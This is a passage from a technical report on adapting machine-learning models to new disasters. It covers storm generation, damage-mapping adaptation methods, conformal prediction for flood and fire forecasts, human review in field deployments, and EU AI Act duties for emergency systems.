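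*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes StormGen, a diffusion model that generates whole rainstorms hour by hour. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a plausible sequence of rainfall maps remains. The user supplies the first hours of a real storm and the desired characteristics, such as duration and peak rainfall.

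Tsao and colleagues tested StormGen on storms beyond its training data by withholding the 96 storm periods in south-east Texas with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave StormGen the start of each withheld storm and requested an extreme storm, without specifying the actual duration or intensity. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the 32 generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. This share did not fall systematically for the most severe storms.

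StormGen did much better than the cyclone networks, which always predicted weakening, but the tasks differ. StormGen was asked for an extreme storm, and a forecaster in the first hour would not know whether to ask for one. StormGen also tends to make storms too long and too wet. From one hour of Harvey's rain, its median version of the storm dropped 268 mm on two Houston watersheds in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data.

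Tsao and colleagues also report that adding generated storms to a short historical record covers more of the floods seen in other years. That test used altered real storms in place of StormGen's output, so the gain is not yet evidence for StormGen. The paper also gives the gain as 60% to 76% in the introduction but 72% to 97% in the results.

Another problem is that synthetic rain has no matching flood measurements on which to train a river model. Engineers would have to calculate the flow with a physics-based model, and the learned model would reproduce that model's errors. This remedy remains unproven because neither study trained a forecasting model on its synthetic storms and tested it on real extremes.

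### Correcting for a different share of damage

Once images of the new event arrive, engineers can make one correction without labels or retraining. Let q be the share of buildings that the detector flags, π the share that are damaged, TPR the share of damaged buildings it flags, and FPR the share of intact buildings it flags. Then q = TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π), which gives

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

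The detector from the start of this report has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.15, and it flags 18.5% of buildings in the lightly damaged town. The formula gives (0.185 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.15), or 5%, which is correct.

Dividing by 0.70 also magnifies chance variation. An estimate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 222 buildings, the number the drone model assessed after Hurricane Debby, and about 1 point with 10,000.

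A large sample does not help if the detector's rates have changed. Suppose that debris and dust in the new town lower the TPR to 0.60 and raise the FPR to 0.30, while 5% of buildings are damaged. The detector then flags

0.60 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 31.5%

of buildings. With the old rates, the formula gives 0.165/0.70, or 24%, nearly five times the true share. A clearly negative estimate would show that something was wrong, but 24% looks plausible.

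Wang and colleagues describe the images of an event as a mixture,

P(x) = π·P_d(x) + (1 − π)·P_n(x),

where P_d describes how damaged buildings look and P_n how undamaged ones look. The correction finds π on the assumption that P_d and P_n have stayed the same. A new disaster often changes all three.

### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is meant to handle changes in appearance. If the features a network extracts from the new event have the same distribution as those from past events, the old classifier may work for both.

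Xu and Noh (2020), in *PhyMDAN*, used this idea to diagnose earthquake damage from vibration sensors in buildings. They added a second network, called a discriminator, that tries to tell from the features which building a recording came from. The feature extractor learns to make

(damage error on labelled buildings) − λ · (discriminator's error)

as small as possible, where λ sets the balance between the two goals. It therefore tends to keep information about damage and discard information that identifies the building. Xu and Noh also gave more weight to labelled buildings that were physically similar to the new one. After learning from simulated buildings, the system detected damage in a real four-storey structure with up to 100% accuracy, and sorted it into five grades with up to 70% accuracy. These are best results on one structure.

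Matching the feature distributions of past and new events can cause errors when the share of damaged buildings differs. Suppose 35% of past buildings are damaged and the classifier flags exactly those. If adaptation gives a new town's buildings the same feature distribution, the classifier will flag 35% of them too. If only 5% are damaged, at least 30 of every 100 buildings will be false alarms, and precision will be at most about 14%.

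### Adapting to unlabelled images of the disaster

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled images that it has to map. It usually doesn't need the old training images, which helps when licences or slow connections prevent responders from using them. A common method, TENT, reduces the entropy of the model's predictions. For a probability p of damage, the entropy is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

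which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Reducing it makes the model more decisive, whether or not it is right. Because most of a typical image shows no damage, the model can become more decisive by calling doubtful areas undamaged. In tests by Ahn, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Disaster Damage Assessment via Change Detection with Vision Foundation Model*, recall on a wildfire was 51% without adaptation and 19% with TENT.

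Their own system, DAVI, finds buildings before and after the disaster using a second model, SAM, which outlines objects in many kinds of images. If SAM's confidence that a building is present drops sharply, the building may have been destroyed. DAVI marks a pixel as damaged if SAM's confidence drops far enough or the old damage model flags the pixel. It then retrains the damage model on these marks, called pseudo-labels, and revises them where the model gives the same answer for altered copies of an image.

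Ahn and colleagues trained the starting model on a Californian wildfire and floods in Nepal, then tested it on three other disasters.

| F1 score | Santa Rosa wildfire | Texas hurricane | Sulawesi tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| TENT | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| SHOT (keeps the old classifier fixed) | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| DAVI | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

DAVI barely improved on SHOT for the wildfire, a type of disaster the starting model had already been trained on. Its large gains came on the hurricane and the tsunami, where the starting model was almost useless. A model trained on more than two disasters would probably have started from a higher score and gained less. On images of the 2023 Turkish earthquake, DAVI scored 0.68 and SHOT 0.42, but this check covered only about 165 image pairs, which the researchers had arranged to have labelled.

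If the old model finds no damage in an image, DAVI labels the whole image undamaged, even if SAM's confidence dropped. This removes many false alarms, but a street of collapsed houses may stay off the rescuers' map if the old model missed all of them.

The winning entry in the 2026 damage-mapping contest also used pseudo-labels. According to *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*, the team first sorted scenes by disaster type, because some disasters mostly destroy buildings and others mostly damage them. The entry's ranking does not show how much the sorting or the pseudo-labels helped.

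### Labelling only damaged buildings

Wang and colleagues' PANDA method uses positive-unlabelled learning, so it needs labels for some damaged buildings in the new event but none for intact ones. An analyst can quickly mark a few collapsed houses and leave the rest unlabelled.

The simplest approach treats every unlabelled building as intact, which fails where damage is widespread. In the area that Wang and colleagues mapped after the 2025 Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, 65% of the buildings were damaged, so most of the intact labels would be wrong. The approach had an F1 score of 3% there.

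PANDA starts with a model trained on past disasters, keeps its classifier fixed and retrains its feature extractor. It moves the features of buildings that seem to belong to the same class closer together, but less strongly when two buildings look very different, because such pairs are more likely to be wrongly matched. It also gives each unlabelled building a provisional label, which starts halfway between damaged and intact and gradually moves towards the class that the building resembles. A second classifier learns from these provisional labels, and the main model learns from the second classifier's predictions only when they are confident enough.

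Wang and colleagues trained the starting model on 14 xBD disasters, none of them a tornado, and tested the adapted versions on three other xBD disasters and two of the Los Angeles fires. PANDA used 400 labelled damaged buildings from each of the three xBD test disasters and 50 from each Los Angeles fire. TPDS and DCPL, two existing adaptation methods, used no labels from the new event.

| F1 score, % | Joplin tornado | Lower Puna volcano | Santa Rosa wildfire | Eaton Fire | Palisades Fire |
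|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39 | 30 | 41 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TPDS | 43 | 76 | 24 | – | – |
| DCPL | 88 | 67 | 85 | 63 | 72 |
| PANDA | 92 | 83 | 91 | 93 | 83 |

DCPL achieved much of the improvement without new labels. PLUE, which also needed none, was slightly more accurate than PANDA on the Santa Rosa wildfire (96.5% against 96.2%). But TPDS, a third such method, made the model worse on that fire, so adapting without labels is risky. PANDA was the only method to exceed 80% on all three xBD disasters.

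Without adaptation, the model classified almost every building in Los Angeles as intact, although its training data included wildfires. Its accuracy on the Eaton Fire was still 86%, because 86% of the buildings there were intact.

Labels for intact buildings are useful too. Ordinary supervised training with 50 damaged and 50 intact buildings scored 84% on the Eaton Fire and 81% on the Palisades Fire. PANDA scored only about two points higher on the Palisades Fire, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. With 400 damaged buildings, PANDA's score on that fire rose to 92%.

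These scores may be somewhat too high. The reference labels for Los Angeles started as a damage map from Microsoft's lab, which experts then reviewed, so any errors the experts missed were treated as correct. The tests also mostly used existing building outlines. When software had to draw the outlines, PANDA's score on the volcano fell from 83% to 61%, but its scores on the tornado and the Santa Rosa wildfire did not fall.

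Finding 400 damaged buildings may also be impractical. In a town of 10,000 buildings with 5% damaged, only 500 are damaged, so analysts who found 400 would have nearly finished the map by hand. If analysts mark only the most obvious ruins, PANDA may have few examples of less visible damage.

### The Rolling Fork workflow

On 24 March 2023, a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, and a satellite photographed the town the next day. In *Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues (2023) describe mapping the damage for the American Red Cross by fitting a model to that image instead of trying to make an older model transfer to it. They delivered the map on 26 March.

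They marked 153 examples on the image, of which 48 were damaged buildings, 71 undamaged buildings and 34 background. They then fine-tuned a network pretrained on ordinary photographs to label every pixel, and scored each of 1,347 buildings by the percentage of its outline that the network labelled damaged. The workflow needs building outlines but no image from before the disaster, and it takes less than two hours per satellite scene. If the resulting map is not good enough, analysts add labels and train again.

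To check the map, Robinson and colleagues labelled another 250 randomly chosen buildings from the image and later compared the map with Red Cross ground surveys.

| Compared with | What counts as damaged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels made from the image | Visible damage | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Ground survey | Major damage or destroyed | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Ground survey | Destroyed only | 0.84 | 0.90 |

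The two ground-survey rows suggest that the map found only about 15% of the buildings with major damage, or between roughly 10% and 20% allowing for rounding, which the overall figures do not show. Of every 1,000 buildings the map flagged, about 862 had major damage or were destroyed, and 840 were destroyed, so only 22 had major damage. Dividing 862 and 840 by their respective recalls gives about 1,076 buildings with either grade and 933 destroyed, which leaves 143 with major damage. This calculation assumes that the last row counts major damage as undamaged, as its description implies. The map would have worked well for a crew searching for collapsed houses, but a relief agency using it to count uninhabitable homes would have missed many.

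Later deployments provide better evidence of the workflow's speed than of its accuracy. The same lab mapped the 2023 Maui wildfire within four hours of receiving images, but routine checks on its HASTE platform rely on an expert's reading of the image instead of a ground survey. In the outside evaluation mentioned earlier, the lab's map of the 2023 Turkish earthquakes flagged only 43% of damaged health facilities. Health facilities are not typical buildings, and earthquake damage can be hard to see from above, so the Rolling Fork figures should not be taken as the usual accuracy.

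### Comparing cost and gain

| Method | Labels from the new event | Time or computation after the event | Result on new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group training | None | None | No reliable gain over ordinary training on general benchmarks |
| Broad pretraining | None | None | No clear gain without adaptation |
| Synthetic extremes | None | None | Not yet tested as training data |
| Label-shift correction | None | One calculation | Corrects the damaged share if only that share has changed |
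| DAVI | None | 50 passes through the images | F1 up by 0.12 to 0.37 |
| PANDA | 50 or 400 damaged buildings | 25,000 training steps, plus labelling | F1 up by 50 to 53 points on xBD, 83 to 93 in Los Angeles |
| ChangeMamba with new labels | Two image pairs | Retraining, plus labelling | Mean overlap up from 39.4% to 43.2% |
| Rolling Fork workflow | 153 examples, plus 250 for checking | Under two hours per scene | Precision 0.86, recall 0.80 |

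The last column cannot be used to rank the methods because it mixes different measures, disasters and starting models. For example, DAVI's F1 score covers damaged areas, while PANDA's covers whole buildings. The Rolling Fork result has no score from an older model for comparison, but it is the only one here from a map that people made during a response and later checked on the ground.

The number of labels also doesn't reliably predict how much a model will improve. In the BRIGHT test by Chen and colleagues, the two labelled image pairs, which would contain about 180 buildings on average, raised ChangeMamba's score by less than four points. Those labels were a small addition to a training set from 13 other disasters, and one pair was used only to choose between versions of the model. In the Rolling Fork workflow, by contrast, all the damage labels came from the new event.

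If marking a building takes 15 seconds, 50 buildings take about 13 minutes and 400 take 100 minutes, not counting the time spent finding damaged ones. The Rolling Fork workflow is the safer choice today for an agency with analysts available. PANDA is worth trying alongside it when the damaged area is large, because its scores in Los Angeles came from very few labels.

Methods that learn without labels still need some labels to check whether they worked. TPDS more than doubled the model's score on the volcano but cut it by two-fifths on the Santa Rosa wildfire, and an agency without labels could not have told whether the model had improved or got worse. Analysts who label a random sample can use part of it for training if they keep the rest for checking.

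## Uncertainty, fallback and human checks in operation

An agency may have to use a model before it has enough labelled data to check it, and even a well-adapted model gets some cases wrong. When a case is uncertain, the software can give a range of river levels, for example, instead of a single level. It can also abstain, hand the case to a person, or switch to a simpler method. None of these measures helps if the model's answer is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

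### When to ask a person

Suppose again that missing a damaged building is 20 times as bad as a wasted visit. Assume also that an analyst's check costs 0.3 times as much as a wasted visit and always gives the right answer. If a building has probability p of being damaged, the average costs are

- 20p for clearing it
- 1 − p for sending a crew
- 0.3 for asking the analyst.

Asking an analyst gives the lowest expected loss when p is between 1.5% and 70%, and outside that range the software can decide alone. As analysts get busier, the loss from each check rises and the range narrows, until it disappears at a loss of about 0.95 per check.

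This rule is only as reliable as the model's probabilities. If the model gives a collapsed house a 1% chance of damage, nobody will check it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction relies on a record of the model's past errors instead of the model's own confidence. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the usual version, which for a river forecast works like this:

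1. Keep n past cases out of training.
2. For each one, calculate a score, such as the distance between the forecast and the measured level.
3. Choose an error level α. Put the scores in order and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, report the range from q below the forecast to q above it.

With 99 past cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new score is ranked with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than q. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will give wide ranges.

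The argument assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. The 90% is also an average over all cases. If one day in ten is a flood day, a range that contains the true level on 95% of ordinary days and 45% of flood days still reaches 90%.

### Why a new disaster breaks the guarantee

A new disaster often makes a model's errors larger, so the new score is no longer equally likely to take each position. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports a similar failure with ranges meant to contain the true strength of a steel sample 90% of the time. They did so only 37.6% of the time when the samples came from a data source held out of training. Across tests in which coverage ran from 37.6% to 91.0%, the average width of the ranges varied only from 357 to 412 megapascals, so width was a poor sign of low coverage. Holding out a data source is much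 like holding out a disaster, although predicting steel strength is very different from mapping damage.

Engineers could treat each disaster as one case and score it by the model's overall error. xView2 has 19 disasters, so a 95% guarantee would have to use the largest of the 19 errors. Any higher guarantee would need a 20th error, so with only 19 the range would have to be infinite. This approach also assumes that the next disaster is a typical draw from the same mix as the past ones, and that assumption fails for a record storm.

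*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) offers a partial remedy by applying the importance weighting described earlier to the past scores. This requires a large set of unlabelled inputs from the new setting, which a satellite pass can supply on the first day. But the method cannot correct for concept shift, such as the apparent change in radar echoes between towns.

### Very high confidence on the river Aare

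Flood planners often want far more than 90% confidence. Ordinary conformal prediction gives a finite range only if there are at least 1/α − 1 past cases, where 1 − α is the confidence level. For 99.99% confidence, that means 9,999 past cases, or more than 27 years of daily forecasts.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, worked around this limit for the Aare in Bern, Switzerland. They fitted a curve from extreme value theory to the largest scores and extended it beyond the largest one on record. For a score s above a high threshold u,

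P(S > s) ≈ P(S > u) · [1 + ξ(s − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ),

where ξ and σ set the shape and scale of the curve. To allow for error in the fit, they used the upper end of a confidence interval for q. They also gave more weight to past days from the same season, because snowmelt and heavy rain make floods more common in late spring and summer.

The method was calibrated on ten years of daily flow and tested on the next 38. The ordinary version gave infinite ranges at the two highest confidence levels. The extreme-value version gave finite ranges and met its target at every level. At 99.99% confidence, though, only 1.4 misses are expected in 38 years, too few to distinguish 99.99% from 99.98%.

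Pasche and colleagues left out all data after 1999 because of a major distribution shift. Their results therefore support extrapolating to rarer floods on a river whose behaviour is fairly stable, but do not show that the ranges would remain reliable after a shift.

### Adjusting the range as forecasts arrive

Gibbs and Candès drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the range after each outcome. They replace the fixed α with a working error level α(t), which they update by

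α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which widens the next range, and each hit raises the level by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level settles where one forecast in ten misses. After 12 misses in a row, the level falls below zero and the range becomes infinite.

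Over T forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(0.9 + γ)/(γT) = 91/T,

whatever happens to the data. This worst-case guarantee is empty for the first hundred or so forecasts, and it takes 910 to bring the difference within 10 percentage points. That is 38 days of hourly forecasts or two and a half years of daily ones. In practice the method can adapt sooner. In a test on share prices, Gibbs and Candès found that it kept close to 90% coverage of the volatility of Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed level failed.

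The update suits a river gauge, which records the true water level soon after each forecast. It does not help in a single great earthquake. If the first magnitude estimate misses the true value, the working level drops from 10% to 9.1% only after the shaking has started, and the next earthquake of that size may be decades away.

Even on a river, a forecast range can have good average coverage over the long run and still miss on the days that matter most. A range that failed on the 36 most dangerous days of every year and on no others would have about 90% coverage. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) reduces this problem with a version of conformal inference that limits the error over shorter periods, though its guarantee weakens when conditions change quickly.

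### A conformal map of fire spread

*Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (Dayan, 2026) applies a related method to maps that predict where a fire will burn the next day. The method sets the probability above which the map flags a pixel, so that on average it misses no more than 5% of the pixels that burn. A second version sorts pixels into "safe", "evacuate" and "monitor", and sends the "monitor" pixels to a person.

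| Model | Burning pixels caught, usual cut-off of 0.5 | Burning pixels caught, conformal cut-off | Map flagged, conformal cut-off | Map sent to a person, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (each pixel separately) | 7% | 94.1% | 63% | 96% |
| U-Net | 39% | 94.7% | 15% | 95% |
| U-Net with a graph network | 72% | 94.8% | 15% | 85% |

The conformal cut-off catches far more fire, but largely because it is so low. The U-Net's map flags any pixel with at least a 0.2% chance of burning. All three models missed slightly more fire than the guaranteed limit of 5%, although the gap is within the margin of error.

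Dayan puts the share of burning pixels at about 5%, but the paper's cost calculation implies about 1.3%. At 1.3%, only about one in twelve of the pixels the U-Net flags would burn.

The second version shows how handing cases over to people can go wrong. Dayan allowed for a change of up to 10% in how common fire is, and this left no pixel in the safe zone. An analyst who has to review 95% of a map is still doing almost the whole job, so software must hand over no more cases than the available people can review.

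The test patches came from the same collection of US fires as the calibration patches, so the results don't show what would happen in a new region or season. Dayan also treated neighbouring pixels as separate cases, but they tend to burn together, so the calibration data contain less information than the same number of independent pixels would.

### Switching to a simpler method

A fallback is useful only if it does not share the main system's weakness. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, recommends combining AI forecasts with traditional ones, which often extrapolate better. Independent forecasts also represent the uncertainty more realistically.

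An agency has to decide in advance when to switch from a learned model to its fallback. It could switch when a drift alarm goes off, but some warning signs appear earlier. For example, a river agency could switch to its physics-based model whenever the rain forecast exceeds anything in the learned model's training data, which it would know before the water rises.

People who serve as the fallback need practice. The Michigan hospital could switch off its sepsis alert because its staff still knew how to look for sepsis without it. SAPEA warns that heavy reliance on large language models can erode analysts' skills and their awareness of the situation, so a dispatch centre that plans to fall back on manual triage should keep doing some triage manually.

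### Drones after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

In 2024, Florida's response teams flew drones over areas hit by two hurricanes, and researchers at Texas A&M University ran a damage model on the images. The model graded 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*.

Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use*, report that getting images to the model took about a day each time, mainly because wireless connections were poor and the field teams had more urgent work. During Hurricane Helene, one set of images was carried by hand to emergency managers, and the researchers could not run the model on it until the drone teams had left.

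At Dekle Beach, the field team shrank the images so they would arrive sooner. The researchers judged the model's output for the smaller images invalid and withheld it. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution images, 82.6% of the labels changed. Correcting misaligned building outlines changed 39.1% of the labels.

*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* reports a 39.1% loss in performance, but Manzini and colleagues measured the share of damage labels that changed with the alignment of building outlines, not the share that became wrong. The figure also appears to come from only 46 buildings, since 18 out of 46 is 39.1%. In a larger test on four disasters absent from training, misaligned outlines lowered the model's macro-F1 only from 0.554 to 0.524. Random guessing over the five damage grades scored 0.175.

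The format of the results was another obstacle. During Debby, the one mapping specialist at an operations centre soon had too much to do, and other staff struggled with the map files. The researchers therefore added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

A member of the research team inspected every output before it went to emergency managers. At 15 seconds per building, one person can check 415 buildings in under two hours, but 10,000 would take about 42 hours. The researchers do not consider this arrangement sustainable. They have not yet measured whether the maps led to faster or better decisions.

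### Whether current models are good enough

Thomas Manzini, who helped build and deploy the Florida system, thinks today's models are good enough to help. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*, he reports that emergency managers are more tolerant of errors than his team expected. In tabletop exercises in Florida, they were open to working with 50% accuracy if the information arrived within a day.

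Speed is a good reason to use a model. Without one, decision-makers typically inspect drone images at least a day after collection, and even a rough map can help them decide where to look first. But although 50% accuracy is well above chance when five damage grades are equally common, it is very poor when most buildings are intact. The managers in the exercises also had not yet experienced the consequences of what they said they would accept.

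*A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), by the same team, reports that practitioners in the two hurricanes immediately inspected roads that the model flagged as damaged, but largely ignored the labels for clear roads. This suggests that people would correct false alarms quickly but may not discover a missed blockage until someone drives into it. The evidence is a field observation, not a controlled comparison, but it fits how a busy team would use such a map.

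Manzini's view is therefore most convincing when an agency uses a map only to choose what people inspect first. If the agency also uses the map to choose which streets to leave uninspected, it needs stricter validation, especially of recall on held-out disasters. It can also check a random sample of the buildings the model labelled undamaged. If all 100 buildings in a sample are intact, the share of damaged buildings among those labelled undamaged is probably below 3%, but that could still mean almost 300 missed buildings out of 10,000.

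### Whether people catch the errors

SAPEA distinguishes systems in which a person must approve each decision from those in which the software acts and a person can step in. Either protects against errors only if the person can understand and question the advice. A dispatcher with two seconds to approve a suggestion may have little real control over it. SAPEA found no evidence yet on how much human control different uses in crisis management need.

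The randomised trial in Sweden came close to testing whether dispatchers notice when the risk score is wrong, but it measured their final choices instead. A direct test would include cases with known errors, vary the time dispatchers have, and count how many errors they catch.

In October 2026, Grist reported a case in which review apparently failed. After Hurricane Isaias, a county emergency manager in Alabama used an AI chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast, then published it. The graphic was meteorologically inaccurate. The account comes from Laura Myers, an emergency management expert at the University of Alabama, who heard about it from a meteorologist. She said the manager had wanted residents to focus on the risk. There is no report that the graphic led anyone into danger.

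A meteorologist spotted the error only after publication. Most agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, according to Grist, but the experts it interviewed believe many staff use it anyway, some through personal accounts. An agency cannot review a chatbot's work if it doesn't know that staff used one. Inexperienced staff may need the most help from a chatbot, but they are also the least able to judge its output.

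Software can make review easier by leaving blanks where it lacks information. When Grist supplied a badly worded flood alert from New Mexico, a model from the company EM1 rewrote it with blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the source of updates. This is a simple form of abstention, and a person has to fill them in before the alert makes sense. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, told Grist that he would let a chatbot draft an alert but would want to control the sending himself.

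### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch or prioritise police, firefighters or ambulances, or to triage emergency patients.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, use representative data for training and testing, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. Article 15 requires robustness against errors and faults, and protection against data poisoning and manipulated inputs. Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring performance once the system is in use. SAPEA interprets the rules on human oversight as forbidding fully autonomous decisions in high-risk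 tasks, even when time is short.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

A damage map or flood warning is not automatically high-risk. According to SAPEA, the high-risk list leaves out general tools for early warning and situational awareness unless they directly affect the dispatch of emergency services or involve public benefits. A damage map that analysts only study could therefore become subject to the high-risk rules once software uses it to rank addresses for crews. Systems that a member state uses only for national security are exempt altogether, which could matter in a terrorist attack.

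SAPEA found that many tools in use or on trial would not fully meet the high-risk requirements. Monitoring after deployment is often missing, and agencies have not consistently tested human oversight under stress. Its examples include damage mapping from satellite images, though the requirements would apply to such a tool only if its use made it high-risk.

### Recommendations without legal force

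SAPEA offers policymakers non-binding options, including shared benchmarks for evaluating AI, AI training for crisis staff, and a European framework for preparing data before a crisis. It also advises against relying on AI for moral trade-offs or for unprecedented crises that lack suitable training data. It considers AI better suited to frequent hazards such as floods and wildfires, though damage-mapping models have struggled with new disasters even of familiar types.

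In the United States, the Markle Foundation (2026) published the AIDE report, on AI for disasters and emergencies, with the research organisations Aspen Digital and RAND. The report recommends six actions: a summit, an education programme, a playbook, pilot projects, further research and an alliance of organisations. These are plans for the initiative's next phase and do not bind emergency agencies or their suppliers.
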